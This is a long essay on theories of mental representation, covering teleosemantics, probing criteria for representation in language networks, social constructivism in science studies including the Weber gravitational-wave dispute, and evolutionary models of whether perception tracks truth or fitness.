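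Dretske later explained representation in terms of function. If a state gains control over some behaviour through learning because it indicates the presence of dogs, then indicating dogs becomes its function. It can perform that function badly, just as a heart can fail to pump blood. Ruth Millikan developed a related theory that starts from the parts of the organism that use the state. In her theory, the state represents whatever condition normally had to hold for those parts to do what they were selected to do. Philosophers call such theories teleosemantic. Campbell's vicarious selectors also owe their functions to earlier selection, but Dretske and Millikan use that history to explain what a state is about.

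Their usual test case is a frog that snaps at flies. A certain state in its visual system triggers the snap, and a small pellet moving past can set off the same state. The frog has made a mistake about the pellet if the state means "fly" or "food", but not if it means "small, dark, moving thing". An account based on what the frog's eye can detect favours "small, dark, moving thing". Millikan's account favours "food", because snapping benefited the rest of the frog only when it caught food.

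The frog's evolutionary history does not obviously settle whether its internal state indicates small, dark, moving things, flies, or food. Where frogs evolved, small, dark, moving things were usually flies, and flies were food, so selection for detecting one was selection for detecting the others. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, argues that existing theories cannot solve this indeterminacy problem, and offers a version of teleosemantics based on explanation instead. Trained networks raise the same problem. When rulers and melanomas appear together in the training images, training rewards a state for indicating either. The engineers' intention to build a melanoma detector is a fact about them rather than the network, whose parameters might have ended up the same if they had wanted something else.

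Donald Davidson's 1987 Swampman thought experiment raises doubts about using history at all to determine what a state represents. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of Davidson. Swampman walks home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to remember them. But his states have no history of selection or learning, so on a strict teleosemantic theory they represent nothing. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports that, in an informal survey of colleagues, this was their main reason for not accepting the theory.

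Some philosophers hold that content depends on history but still allow Swampman to acquire it. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, allows his states to gain content if the structures behind them persist because of the kind of cause that confers functions. Nicholas Shea, as Landau and Keren explain, accepts that Swampman has no settled content at first but thinks he acquires it as he learns from feedback. Shea's view easily covers trained networks, since they have a history of feedback. It still implies that a network whose weights matched a trained network's by pure chance would initially represent nothing, although it would pass every test the trained network passed. History may help determine what a state means, but experiments on the finished system can't show that the system had that history.

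### Conditions for a language network

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), Jacqueline Harding sets aside the question of history and proposes three criteria that an experimenter could check. For a pattern of activations to represent a property of the input, such as whether a noun is singular, the pattern must carry information about the property, the network must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the pattern to misrepresent the property.

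The test for information uses a probe, a simple function trained to read the property from the activations. The probe's average penalty on new examples is an upper limit on the remaining uncertainty about the property, so subtracting it from the initial uncertainty gives a lower limit on mutual information. If singular and plural nouns are equally common, the initial uncertainty is 1 bit, and a probe with an average penalty of 0.2 bits would show that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about whether a noun is singular or plural.

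To test whether a network uses information about a property, a researcher alters its activations so that they carry less information about that property but no less about anything else. If the network uses the information, its output should get worse in a way that fits the property. Suppose a network continuing "the man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If removing information about number makes the two equally likely, the network was probably using that information. If the network instead gives "was" 99 per cent and "were" 1 per cent, the change has damaged something else.

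The last test instead examines the network's mistakes. Harding imagines that BERT, an older language model, judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and that someone attributes the error to BERT treating "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, a researcher changes the activations so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, without changing anything else. If BERT then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the original activations misrepresented the word.

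Nobody can carry out these tests perfectly, because that would require checking every plausible way the network might read its own activations and controlling for every other property. Harding therefore treats the tests as an ideal that experiments approach to different degrees, and offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory rather than as a definition. A milder form of the frog's problem also remains. If two properties nearly always occur together in the training data and no intervention can separate them, Harding allows that it may be indeterminate which one the network represents.

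*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the criteria to a small network that judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. A pair of diamonds matches a pair of smiling faces because the objects within each pair are the same. A natural algorithm checks each pair for sameness and then compares the answers. Researchers had found this algorithm in the network, but only by looking along new directions in the space of activations, not at individual neurons. An internal state that stands for "this pair is the same" carries that information, and changing the state changes the network's answer.

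Misrepresentation is harder to establish. Suppose the network treats one mismatched pair as the same. It may have represented the pair wrongly, or it may have correctly computed a slightly different relation, "the same, or this particular pair". The second description fits its behaviour perfectly. This is Fodor's disjunction problem again, and it remains even though we can inspect every number in the network. The paper suggests two grounds for preferring the simpler algorithm. It may predict more, or a larger system may treat the odd answer as an error and correct it. The appeal to correction works best during training. Afterwards, something outside the network usually has to make the correction.

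Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, thinks that misrepresentation should not be a criterion for representation. Yetman's conditions are that a state carries information about a feature, that the system can exploit this information, that doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and that the state plays a causal part in producing that behaviour. Robust behaviour need not be successful. A driver who always reads a map of Toronto upside down will reliably get lost, but still has a map. If a map shows the highways correctly and everything else wrongly, a driver who keeps to the highways will do as well as one with a perfect map. Yetman concludes that a representation's accuracy does not by itself explain whether behaviour succeeds or fails.

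This is a fair objection to tying representation closely to success, but it is weaker against Harding's criterion, which requires only that error be possible. The highway map easily meets that criterion, since most of the map is wrong. Yetman's stronger objection is that Harding defines representation relative to one task, whereas having a map of Toronto should help explain journeys between any two points in the city. A state that a network uses in only one task could be a heuristic for that task, so use across many tasks is better evidence of a world model.

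Yetman also argues that language models do not always look up stored answers, and cites an experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick. They gave a language model sixty pairs of numerical colour codes and colour names from one part of the spectrum, then asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its top three answers 34 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent when the pairs were shuffled at random. The figure was 36 per cent when the researchers changed all the pairs but kept the relations between colours intact, which produced pairs the model could hardly have memorised.

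A critic might say that such models retrieve approximate matches instead of exact ones. Yetman's example is a translator that sorts words by the pairs of letters they contain. It has learned that "kitten" is *chaton* in French, so it gives the same translation for the unfamiliar word "kitty", which shares three letter pairs with "kitten". Yetman replies that this is still representation, because the program compares the word with stored representations of letter pairs. That seems right, but calling something a representation guarantees little. The same program would also translate "mitten" as *chaton*, because "mitten" shares four letter pairs with "kitten".

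## Social constructivism and its critics

Theories of knowledge such as Nozick's compare a belief with a fact, for instance whether a barn stands in a field. The philosopher who invents the example stipulates the fact. Scientists investigating something new can't do that, because they can check an observation only against other observations. Constructivists start from this difficulty and argue that people build knowledge rather than copy it from the world. The term "constructivism" covers several quite different claims, and an objection that refutes one may not refute the others.

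### Keys that fit and paint that matches

Radical constructivism is a theory about individual knowers. Its best-known defender, Ernst von Glasersfeld, distinguishes matching from fitting in *An Introduction to Radical Constructivism* (1984). New paint matches a wall if it has the same colour. A key fits a lock if it opens it, and keys of quite different shapes can open the same lock. Von Glasersfeld argues that knowledge only ever fits the world. A belief is "viable" if it helps its holder reach a goal, and its success shows only that it is one way to reach that goal. Nobody can find out whether the belief also matches the world, because a person can test one perception of an apple only against another perception.

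Von Glasersfeld drew support from evolution. He argued that the environment kills organisms that aren't viable but does not shape the ones that are, so we can't infer anything about an objective world from how the survivors behave. He thought Campbell's theory supported this conclusion, although Campbell remained a realist.

This goes too far, because what survives elimination is evidence about the environment. Selection left only those small aquatic organisms that go down when too hot and up when too cold, so a biologist who found them could infer that the water had been warmer near the surface. Similarly, a burglar's key may have any handle, but its teeth have to lift the pins of that lock. Von Glasersfeld could correctly answer that "water" and "warmer" are the biologist's own concepts, but a description in human concepts can still be right or wrong about the lake.

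The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela reached a similar position by studying the nervous system. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Epistemology, introduction*, they argue that a nervous system has no absolute way to distinguish a perception from a hallucination. In *The Tree of Knowledge* (1987), they imagine a man who has lived his whole life in a submarine. People on the shore congratulate him on avoiding the reefs, but he has no idea what a reef is. He has only kept the readings on his dials in certain relations to one another. For Maturana and Varela, the reefs are part of the onlookers' description and play no part in how the navigator works.

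The navigator may be unable to tell a true reading from a false one, but if someone cut the sonar cable and fed the dials a recording, the submarine would sooner or later hit a reef. That would show that the navigation had depended on the reefs all along, whether or not the navigator had a word for them.

### The same causes for true and false beliefs

In the 1970s David Bloor and Barry Barnes, at the University of Edinburgh, developed the strong programme in the sociology of knowledge. Many philosophers had thought sociologists should explain only mistaken beliefs. Larry Laudan, for example, held that a belief needed a sociological explanation only when its rational merits could not account for it. Bloor instead proposed four rules, under which sociologists should look for the causes of beliefs, explain both true and false beliefs, use the same types of cause for both, and apply these rules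 to sociology itself. *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"* quotes his remark that other causes will naturally work alongside the social ones.

The third rule, symmetry, is the most disputed. The sociologist Harry Collins defends a similar rule, which he calls methodological relativism. His example is the search for the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists once thought carried light. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley found no such motion in 1887. Dayton Miller later found a drift of 11 kilometres per second, using what people then considered the most sensitive instrument of its kind, and won a prize for the result. In *What's wrong with relativism?* (1998), Collins asks why most physicists nevertheless believed Michelson and Morley. He rules out the answer "because special relativity is true", since physicists at the time were still trying to find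 out whether it was.

The symmetry rule is sensible for historians, and it does not imply that all beliefs are equally good. In Briatte's *Interview with David Bloor* (2007), Bloor says that symmetry requires equal curiosity about true and false beliefs, and that the wording of the rule assumes a difference between them. He rejects the idea that "anything goes". He also accepts that a material world influences what scientists believe, and criticises Collins for leaving it out of his explanations.

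Barnes and Bloor hold that it makes no sense to call some standards of reasoning "really rational as distinct from merely locally accepted as such" (quoted in Freedman 2005, *Naturalized epistemology, or what the Strong Programme can't explain*). Freedman agrees with them about standards but rejects symmetry. Someone who drops a belief because it contradicts the evidence is following a standard, even if that standard has a social origin. Freedman doubts that following a standard is the same type of cause as a grudge or a mind-altering drug.

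Symmetry can survive this objection if "type of cause" is broad enough, but then it establishes little. A working thermometer and one stuck at 20 degrees work by the same physics, but the room's temperature helps explain only the working one's reading. Similarly, a historian could explain the beliefs on both sides of a dispute by training, rivalry and experiment, and still find that only one side's belief depended on the thing in dispute.

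### What exactly is constructed

The anthropologist and philosopher Bruno Latour spent two years observing a laboratory at the Salk Institute in California. In *Laboratory Life*, Latour and Woolgar (1979) describe how scientists there and elsewhere established facts. Their main case is TRF, a substance from the brain that makes the pituitary gland release a hormone. They rank scientific statements in five types, from guesses at the end of a paper, through claims that come with qualifications or cited evidence, to plain statements with no author or doubt attached. Scientists negotiate, spend money and do experiments to move their own statements up this ranking and their rivals' down. For Latour and Woolgar, a statement becomes a fact when disputing it would take more resources than anyone has, and its reality is "the consequence rather than the cause" of scientific work.

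The philosopher Ian Hacking asked in *The Social Construction of What?* (1999) whether people who call something socially constructed mean the object or the idea of it. In the case of TRF, scientists clearly made the concept, the accepted statement and the purified sample, but not the molecule in the brain of a sheep outside the laboratory. Kuukkanen, in *Demystification of early Latour*, argues that Latour's claims mostly concern the things scientists made. If a "fact" is by definition a statement that a community has stopped questioning, then the community made it a fact. Kuukkanen adds that a constructed thing can still be real, as a telephone is.

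Hacking also identified three questions on which constructivists and their opponents really disagree. The first is whether an equally successful science could have developed without, say, TRF. The second is whether the world has a structure before anyone describes it. The third is whether scientific results endure because of the evidence or because of something outside the science.

The TRF case gives constructivists some difficulty. *Is scientific knowledge socially constructed?* (2023) retells it as a series of models that became more or less probable as evidence came in. Chemists first proposed a simple chain of three amino acids, but the evidence went against it. They then tried a chain with one end blocked, and finally one with a ring at one end and an amide group at the other. Roger Guillemin worked with tissue from sheep and his rival Andrew Schally with tissue from pigs, and they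 shared a Nobel Prize for the result. Negotiation alone does not explain why competitors with strong reasons to disagree settled on the same molecule. They were not fully independent, however, because they had worked together in Houston for five years.

According to *The philosophy of Bruno Latour part II* (2011), Latour asked in 2004 whether he had been wrong to help invent science studies, partly because conspiracy theorists had taken up its arguments.

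### Weber's bars and the experimenters' regress

The best-documented case for constructivism concerns gravitational waves, the ripples in space and time that Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts. Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, hung a large aluminium bar in a vacuum and fitted it with crystals that turn vibrations into a voltage. A passing wave should make the bar ring very slightly, but heat and traffic also make it ring. Weber therefore used two bars far apart and counted the peaks that appeared in both at once. He then shifted one record in time and counted again to see how many matches chance would produce. In 1969 he announced about seven more matches a day than expected by chance.

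Franklin's *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* (2010) puts this rate at about a thousand times what calculations from Einstein's theory allowed. Six other groups built detectors and found nothing. Collins recalls in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (2016) that he began interviewing the physicists in 1972, at the height of the dispute. His book *Changing Order* (1985) made the episode famous.

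Collins argues that the six failures could not settle the matter by themselves. Someone who builds a laser can see whether it fires, but a gravitational-wave detector that registers nothing may be working well when there are no waves to detect, or it may be missing waves that are there. Physicists can't tell which without knowing whether waves are arriving, and they need a good detector to find that out. Collins calls this circle the experimenters' regress.

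A small calculation shows how the regress can divide reasonable people. Suppose that half of all detectors are good, that a good one shows peaks exactly when there are waves, and that a bad one shows peaks half the time regardless. A supporter of Weber who is 90 per cent sure of the waves sees one silent detector. By Bayes's theorem, the supporter should still be 75 per cent sure of the waves and give the detector a 17 per cent chance of being good. A sceptic who started at 10 per cent should give the same detector a 64 per cent chance. But the regress weakens as results accumulate. After six silent detectors with unrelated faults, the supporter's confidence in the waves should fall from 90 per cent to about 1 per cent. The supporter can stay confident only by supposing that all six share a fault.

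Weber did suggest a fault that most of his critics shared, which was that they processed their signals with a linear algorithm rather than the non-linear one he preferred. Franklin recounts that the critics then ran Weber's algorithm on their own data and still found nothing. They also tested their detection by feeding pulses of known energy into their bars, and their method detected the pulses while Weber's missed them. Weber later argued that the real waves must be longer than his critics assumed, but another physicist, Ronald Drever, had already looked for longer ones and found none.

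Other evidence against Weber did not depend on any view about gravitational waves. He admitted to a programming error that had created false matches between his bars. He also reported matches between two records that turned out to have been made four hours apart. His early peaks followed a 24-hour cycle that seemed to point to the centre of the galaxy, but gravitational waves pass through the Earth, so the cycle should have lasted 12 hours.

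Collins stresses that when the physicists explained in his interviews whom they trusted, they mentioned honesty, personality, the size of a laboratory, the prestige of a university and even nationality. He concludes that no set of scientific criteria could establish who was right. Feiten, in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, points out that this doesn't follow, because people may use non-scientific criteria even when scientific ones exist.

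Collins has a better argument about the test pulses. The critics made them with an electrostatic force at one end of the bar, but a gravitational wave acts on the whole bar. Treating the two as equivalent is an assumption, and Collins thinks Weber could have defended himself for longer by rejecting it. One physicist did reject it, and tried to calibrate a detector with a small rotating bar instead. This shows that calibration can't end a dispute unless people agree on what counts as calibration, but it doesn't make the matches four hours apart any more credible.

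A campaign also helped end the dispute. A physicist whom Collins calls Q wrote an unusually forceful paper because an ordinary one "would have just sunk without trace". By 1975 nearly everyone agreed that Weber was wrong. Collins denies having said that the critics were irrational, and he explains convincingly how the argument ended and why it ended when it did. He gives much less reason to think that it could as easily have ended the other way. In 2015 far more sensitive instruments, which use lasers instead of bars, detected gravitational waves much weaker than those Weber had reported. Under Collins's own rule, historians may not use that discovery to explain what physicists believed in 1975, but they may still use it to judge whether those physicists were right.

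### Self-refutation and the origins of belief

Critics often say that constructivism refutes itself. If every belief has social causes, so does belief in the strong programme. Bloor accepts this, as his fourth rule requires, but replies that the objection wrongly assumes that a belief with social causes must be false.

This reply doesn't help those who make consensus the final criterion of truth. Most philosophers reject that view, so by its own standard it is false among philosophers. The view also implies that a whole community can't be wrong. Most geologists rejected continental drift until the 1960s, so on the consensus view, the claim that the continents had been moving for millions of years became true only in that decade. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Epistemological Constructivism* rejects consensus as the sole test for a more practical reason, that people can adapt well using models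 nobody else agrees with. In Heylighen's scheme, agreement is one of many things that help a belief survive.

Bloor comes close to the view that group acceptance makes an idea correct when he defines knowledge, for a sociologist's purposes, as whatever a group collectively endorses. But in Briatte's interview, he says that most people in his field probably see the strong programme as outdated, and that he suspects they are wrong. His suspicion would make little sense if acceptance made an idea correct.

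The origin of a belief does not settle whether it is true. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him while he dozed and saw a snake seize its own tail, and benzene does have a ring. Origins can still be relevant evidence, because if people would have held a belief whatever the facts were, their holding it gives no reason to think it true. Nozick's third condition was meant to capture this. Showing that a belief fails this condition takes more than a list of social influences. Q's campaign affected what physicists believed about Weber, but so did the lack of signals from detectors that would probably have responded to strong waves.

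### Success, and theories that later failed

In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam made what is now called the no-miracles argument, that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least approximately true. Bas van Fraassen gave a Darwinian reply in 1980, arguing that current theories succeed because scientists dropped the ones that failed, just as mice flee from cats because the mice that didn't flee have died out. This explains why surviving theories have good records, but not why one of them should be right about a kind of phenomenon nobody had tested. In 1818, for instance, Augustin Fresnel proposed a wave theory of light. Siméon Poisson deduced from it that the shadow of a small disc should have a bright spot at its centre, which he thought absurd, but François Arago did the experiment and found the spot.

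Latour and Woolgar answer the argument from success by comparing scientific facts to steam engines. Nobody marvels that steam engines run all over the world, because they run only where someone has laid rails. Scientific facts, they say, likewise hold only where people have extended the network of instruments and skills that produced them. This is a fair description of a hormone test that works only in properly equipped laboratories. It is less convincing for Halley's comet, which returned in 1758 as Edmond Halley had predicted. Astronomers needed telescopes and tables to recognise the comet, but its return did not depend on them.

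P. D. Magnus and Craig Callender's 2004 objection, that the no-miracles argument ignores base rates, is harder to answer. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidate theories are approximately true and all 10 succeed, while 5 per cent of the 990 false ones succeed by luck. That gives about 50 successful false theories, so only about one successful theory in six is true. If the tests are so strict that only one false theory in a thousand passes, then about 10 of the 11 successful theories are true. Surprising predictions such as Poisson's spot therefore count for much more than a good fit to known data, although nobody knows the real proportions.

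Another reason for caution is the pessimistic induction, the argument that because so many successful theories turned out to be false, today's probably will too. In 1981 Laudan listed once-successful theories that scientists had since abandoned, among them the caloric theory, which treated heat as a fluid. Newton's formula for the speed of sound, √(*P*/*ρ*), where *P* is the pressure of the air and *ρ* its density, gives about 280 metres per second at 0 °C, but the true speed is about 331. Pierre-Simon Laplace reasoned that compression squeezes caloric out of the air and warms it, and corrected the formula to √(*γP*/*ρ*), where *γ* is a ratio of two heat capacities, about 1.4 for air. The corrected formula gives the right answer, though caloric does not exist.

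Realists usually reply that the successful parts of old theories tend to survive. John Worrall gave this reply a precise form in *Structural Realism: The Best of Both Worlds?* (1989). Fresnel thought that light was a vibration in an elastic ether. From this he worked out how much light a surface such as glass reflects. If a ray arrives at angle *i* to the perpendicular and continues into the glass at angle *r*, the reflected fraction of the wave's amplitude is

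sin(*i* − *r*)/sin(*i* + *r*) or tan(*i* − *r*)/tan(*i* + *r*),

depending on whether the light vibrates across the plane containing the rays or within it. Squaring these gives the fraction of the energy. For light that strikes ordinary glass at 45 degrees, the results are about 9 per cent and 0.8 per cent. James Clerk Maxwell's theory replaced vibrations in a solid with changing electric and magnetic fields, and later physicists gave up the ether altogether, but these equations stayed exactly the same. Worrall concludes that Fresnel was wrong about what light is and right about its structure, meaning the relations between its quantities. Laplace's formula survived the end of caloric in the same way.

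Worrall admits that Fresnel's case is unusually clean. More often an old equation survives as an approximation, as Newton's laws do at low speeds. The mathematician Max Newman raised a deeper difficulty in 1928, when he showed that if we know only the structure of something, we know almost nothing about it. Any nine teacups have the structure of a tic-tac-toe board if we can choose which sets of three count as rows. To describe the teacups themselves, we have to specify a relation that holds between them regardless of our choice, such as which ones touch. The same applies to Craik's idea that a model shares its "relation-structure" with the process it imitates. The shared relations have to affect how both the model and the process behave.

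### A good model or an accepted one

Suppose clinics everywhere came to trust a network that diagnoses melanoma partly from the rulers in the photographs. If consensus is the final criterion, the network is a good model as long as the trust lasts. Von Glasersfeld would call it viable in those clinics until they stopped using rulers. The doctors' opinion of it would not matter to him, because viability depends on reaching a goal.

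Bloor would want the same kind of explanation for the doctors' trust as for any later distrust. He could also call the network bad by the medical profession's own standards of evidence, but he would deny that any higher standard justifies them. Latour and Woolgar would focus on the resources needed to object. A critic with no images and no laboratory would fail, while one who could lay scale bars over photographs of harmless moles might turn an accepted fact back into a claim.

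A realist would say that the network was a bad model from the start and that the scale bars only revealed it. A structural realist would add that it had learned a relation between rulers and diagnoses when it needed one between skin features and disease. Agreement adds little to the realist's case unless the sources that agree have different faults, and this also holds for neural networks. Six detectors that found no signal were evidence against Weber because different groups had built them, and the evidence became stronger once those groups had also tried his algorithm.

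## Whether selection favours accurate representations or only useful ones

Von Glasersfeld held that a successful belief need only fit the world, not match it. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman makes a similar claim about perception. He and his colleagues use evolutionary game theory, which models how strategies spread according to their payoffs, and conclude that natural selection favours useful perceptions over accurate ones. Several critics have built similar models and found that the conclusion changes when an animal must use the same perceptions for more than one purpose.

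### The interface theory of perception

Hoffman compares perception to a computer desktop. A file's icon may be blue and sit in a corner of the screen, but the file is neither blue nor in a corner. The icon is useful because it hides the circuits and lets people open or delete the file. In Hoffman's interface theory, the objects we see are icons like this, and so are space and time. A recent defence of the theory, *Interfacing consciousness*, gives a probability of "almost certainly zero" that an apple someone sees exists independently of how they observe it.

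The argument starts from the difference between a thing's properties and its value to an animal. Hoffman and Singh (2012) point out that this value also depends on the animal, its condition and what it is doing. *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty water, so that nearly fresh water and very salty water are equally bad. A frog with only two percepts, or distinct perceptual states, would do best with one for "good" and one for "bad", but then it couldn't tell nearly fresh water from very salty water. Hoffman calls such an encoding an interface. In his simulations, an accurate or "veridical" encoding keeps the order of the salt levels, so one percept covers the low levels and the other covers the high ones.

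The two encodings coincide if payoffs rise or fall steadily with the amount of salt. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, by members of Hoffman's group, argues that payoffs generally do not preserve such structure. If someone assigned eleven different payoffs at random to eleven salt levels, the chance of a steady rise or fall would be 2 in 11!, about one in 20 million. But payoffs in nature are not random, and water slightly saltier than the ideal is usually almost as good. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor made a similar objection, as Martínez notes in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*.

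Hoffman's favourite example from nature is an Australian jewel beetle whose males try to mate with beer bottles because the glass is shiny and brown, like a female's wing cases. This shows that the beetle relies on a heuristic, but not that it sees the bottle wrongly, since it may correctly represent a shiny brown surface. Philosophers found the same uncertainty about what a frog represents when it snaps at pellets.

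### What the fitness-beats-truth theorem compares

In *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, Prakash, Stephens and colleagues imagine two organisms that compete for food or territory. Both have the same senses and know how common each state of the world is, how likely it is to cause each percept, and how much fitness it yields. They differ only in how they choose between percepts. The "Truth" organism works out the most probable state behind each percept and picks the percept whose most probable state yields the most fitness. The "Fitness-only" organism averages the fitness from all the states that could have caused a percept, weighted by their probabilities given that percept, and picks the percept with the highest average.

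In their numerical example, three foods are worth 20, 4 and 3 points, and an organism must choose between two stimuli, which we can think of as smells. Given the first smell, the probabilities of the three foods are 1/13, 9/13 and 3/13. Given the second, they are 3/15, 3/15 and 9/15. An organism using the Truth strategy takes the first smell to mean the 4-point food and the second to mean the 3-point food, so it chooses the first and earns 5 points on average. An organism using the Fitness-only strategy chooses the second and earns 6.6 on average, because that smell has a 20 per cent chance of coming from the 20-point food, compared with 8 per cent for the first.

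By definition, Fitness-only prefers a choice with the highest expected payoff. The theorem shows that if there are *n* percepts, and the payoffs and the probabilities of the states could be anything, the probability that Fitness-only drives Truth to extinction in a large population is at least (*n* − 3)/(*n* − 1). That is a third for 4 percepts, 78 per cent for 10 and 98 per cent for 100. The remaining 2/(*n* − 1) is the proof's estimate of how often both organisms prefer the same percept.

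This estimate treats the two preferences as unrelated, but both depend on the same payoffs. If similar states have similar payoffs, the payoff of the most probable state will often be close to the average, and the organisms will tend to agree. They will always agree if each percept has only one possible cause.

A bigger problem is that both organisms have the same percepts, so the theorem does not compare accurate percepts with inaccurate ones. Truth loses because it considers only the most likely possibility, like a doctor who sends a patient home because flu is more probable than meningitis. The theorem applies equally whether the winner calculates its averages from a detailed model of what causes each percept or selection has given it one stored number per percept, much like an entry in the tic-tac-toe table.

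### Animals with more than one goal

The simulations by Hoffman's group compare different percepts, but they use one payoff function at a time. Hoffman and Singh asked whether perception would become more accurate if it served many payoff functions. They left the question open, though Berke and colleagues quote them as seeing "no principled reason why" it should.

The psychologist Barton Anderson argued in 2015 that an animal needs to know more than how good its situation is. *Between Interface and Truth* (Dalla Riva, 2026) explains his point that an animal which senses only that its salt level is bad cannot tell whether it needs more salt or less. The aquatic organism that must go down when it is too hot and up when it is too cold has the same problem. If both conditions felt the same, it would have to respond to both in the same way, and no set of rules could keep it alive. Hoffman could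 answer that going up and going down have different payoffs. A percept tuned to both payoffs would indeed separate hot from cold, but it would also track temperature.

Martínez put a similar idea into a model based on bark beetles, which choose trees by both smell and bark colour. A scent varies between 0 and 1, and the beetle's sense of smell encodes it as one of four signals. When the payoff has a single peak in the middle of the range, the best interface encoding yields a payoff of 0.67 and the best order-preserving one only 0.48. In the beetle's case, the payoff peaks at 0.2 on dark trees and at 0.8 on light ones. Because the beetle can see the bark colour, it can use the same order-preserving encoding for both, taking the lowest signal on dark trees and the highest on light ones. This yields 0.66, compared with 0.44 for the best interface encoding.

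These figures depend partly on how the animal uses its signals. In the version with one peak, it always takes the highest-ranked signal, so with an order-preserving encoding it prefers the strongest scent even though a medium one benefits it most. An animal that could learn which signal benefits it most would probably lose much less.

The agents in Berke and colleagues' simulations have this ability. Each agent sees each of eleven possible amounts of a resource as either red or green. It knows the current payoff function, works out which colour pays more on average, and chooses a resource of that colour. Every payoff function rises to a single peak and then falls. An agent's colours stay the same when the payoff function changes. After 100 choices, agents produce offspring in proportion to their total payoffs, and each of the eleven colour assignments has a 0.1 per cent chance of switching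 in each offspring. The researchers ran populations of 1,000 agents for 1,500 generations, with 1,000 runs for each number of payoff functions.

In 8 per cent of runs with one payoff function, the most common encoding at the end preserved order. The figure rose to 12 per cent with five functions, more than half with 200, and 97 per cent with 2,000. Only about 1 per cent of the 2,048 possible encodings preserve order, so chance does not explain these results. A second set of simulations showed that a few payoff functions can be enough for order-preserving encodings to become the most common, if the functions are different. With two functions, this happened in 91 per cent of runs when they overlapped by about half, and in every run when they overlapped by about a tenth.

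Berke and colleagues' conclusion that people "perceive the world as it is" goes well beyond these results. With two colours, an encoding counts as veridical if it divides the scale once. The encodings that usually won assigned one colour to five amounts and the other to six, so an agent that had evolved "veridical" perception couldn't tell the smallest amount from the fifth smallest. The result also requires neighbouring amounts to have similar payoffs. If payoffs varied irregularly along the scale, the researchers would expect no encoding to have an advantage.

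The argument also assumes that goals do not change what an animal perceives. Berke and colleagues give the example of the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. They acknowledge that psychologists disagree about how far this holds for perception in general.

### Which distinctions selection preserves

Dalla Riva asks which states of the world perception distinguishes, rather than whether perception is accurate. The world has a finite number of states, and state *w* has probability π(*w*). The states that produce the same percept form a cell *C*, whose total probability is π(*C*). A task *f* assigns a payoff *f*(*w*) to each state, and µ weights each task by how often it arises and how much it matters. The animal must estimate the payoff from the percept alone. Its best estimate is the average payoff in the cell, and its error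 is the squared difference between that estimate and the true payoff.

The task distance between two states is the average squared difference between their payoffs:

σ²(*w*₁, *w*₂) = E<sub>*f*∼µ</sub>[(*f*(*w*₁) − *f*(*w*₂))²],

where E is the average over tasks, using the weights in µ. The tasks separate two states if this distance is greater than zero. The separation condition holds for the whole world if the tasks separate every pair of different states. The mean squared error of an encoding *p* is then

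*R*(*p*) = ½ Σ<sub>*C*</sub> (1/π(*C*)) Σ<sub>*w*₁,*w*₂∈*C*</sub> π(*w*₁) π(*w*₂) σ²(*w*₁, *w*₂).

The first sum covers the cells, and the second covers all pairs of states within a cell, counting each pair in both orders. Only pairs of states that share a percept add to the error, so the error is zero if and only if the encoding never merges two states that the tasks separate.

Suppose the frog meets four equally likely salt levels, where the value of laying eggs is 0, 1, 1 and 0. The value of feeding at the same levels is 1, 1, 0 and 0, because the frog eats larvae that live in fresher water. If the frog has two percepts and uses one for levels 2 and 3 and the other for levels 1 and 4, it makes no errors about egg-laying. But each percept covers one level where feeding is worth 1 and one where it is worth 0, so the frog's best estimate for feeding is always 0.5 and its mean squared error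 is 0.25.

The formula gives the same result. Levels 2 and 3 have the same payoff for eggs but differ by 1 for feeding, so with equal weights their task distance is 0.5. Their cell has probability ½ and adds ½ × 2 × (2 × ¼ × ¼ × 0.5) = 0.0625 to the error. Levels 1 and 4 add the same amount. The total is 0.125, which is the average of 0 for eggs and 0.25 for feeding.

| Levels that share a percept | Error for eggs | Error for feeding | Average |
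|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3; 1 and 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 1 and 2; 3 and 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 1 and 3; 2 and 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 and 3 only | 0 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every pair of levels differs on at least one task, so only an encoding with four percepts serves both tasks without error. With two percepts, the order-preserving encoding in the second row does no better than the interface in the first. In Berke's simulations, merging neighbouring amounts caused the least loss because their payoffs were similar and their task distances therefore small, not because the formula rewards order itself.

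Dalla Riva writes that selection preserves "exactly" the distinctions that the tasks require. The theorem is slightly weaker, because an encoding that also keeps unnecessary distinctions has zero error too. Selection removes the unnecessary distinctions only if percepts are scarce or extra ones reduce fitness. The percepts also don't have to resemble salt levels. The frog could see the four levels as blue, red, green and yellow in any order, and the colours need not show that level 2 lies between levels 1 and 3. The theorem therefore guarantees at most a world model in the weakest sense, which represents the state but need not share Craik's "relation-structure" with the world.

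The error formula shows which encodings are best but not whether evolution produces them. To address this, Dalla Riva assumes that fitness falls in proportion to error and proves that the best encodings mutation can reach come to dominate a very large population, although mutation keeps producing some others. The best reachable encodings may not be the best possible ones, because development may rule out the steps that lead to those.

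In simulations with eleven states and eleven percepts, about 63 per cent of a population came to distinguish every state when all the task distances were close to 1. The share fell to about 17 per cent when the smallest distance was about 0.22, and to near zero when it was much smaller. The populations that merged states still had errors as low as the others or lower, because the merged states had nearly equal payoffs. Low average error is therefore weak evidence that a system distinguishes all the states its tasks separate.

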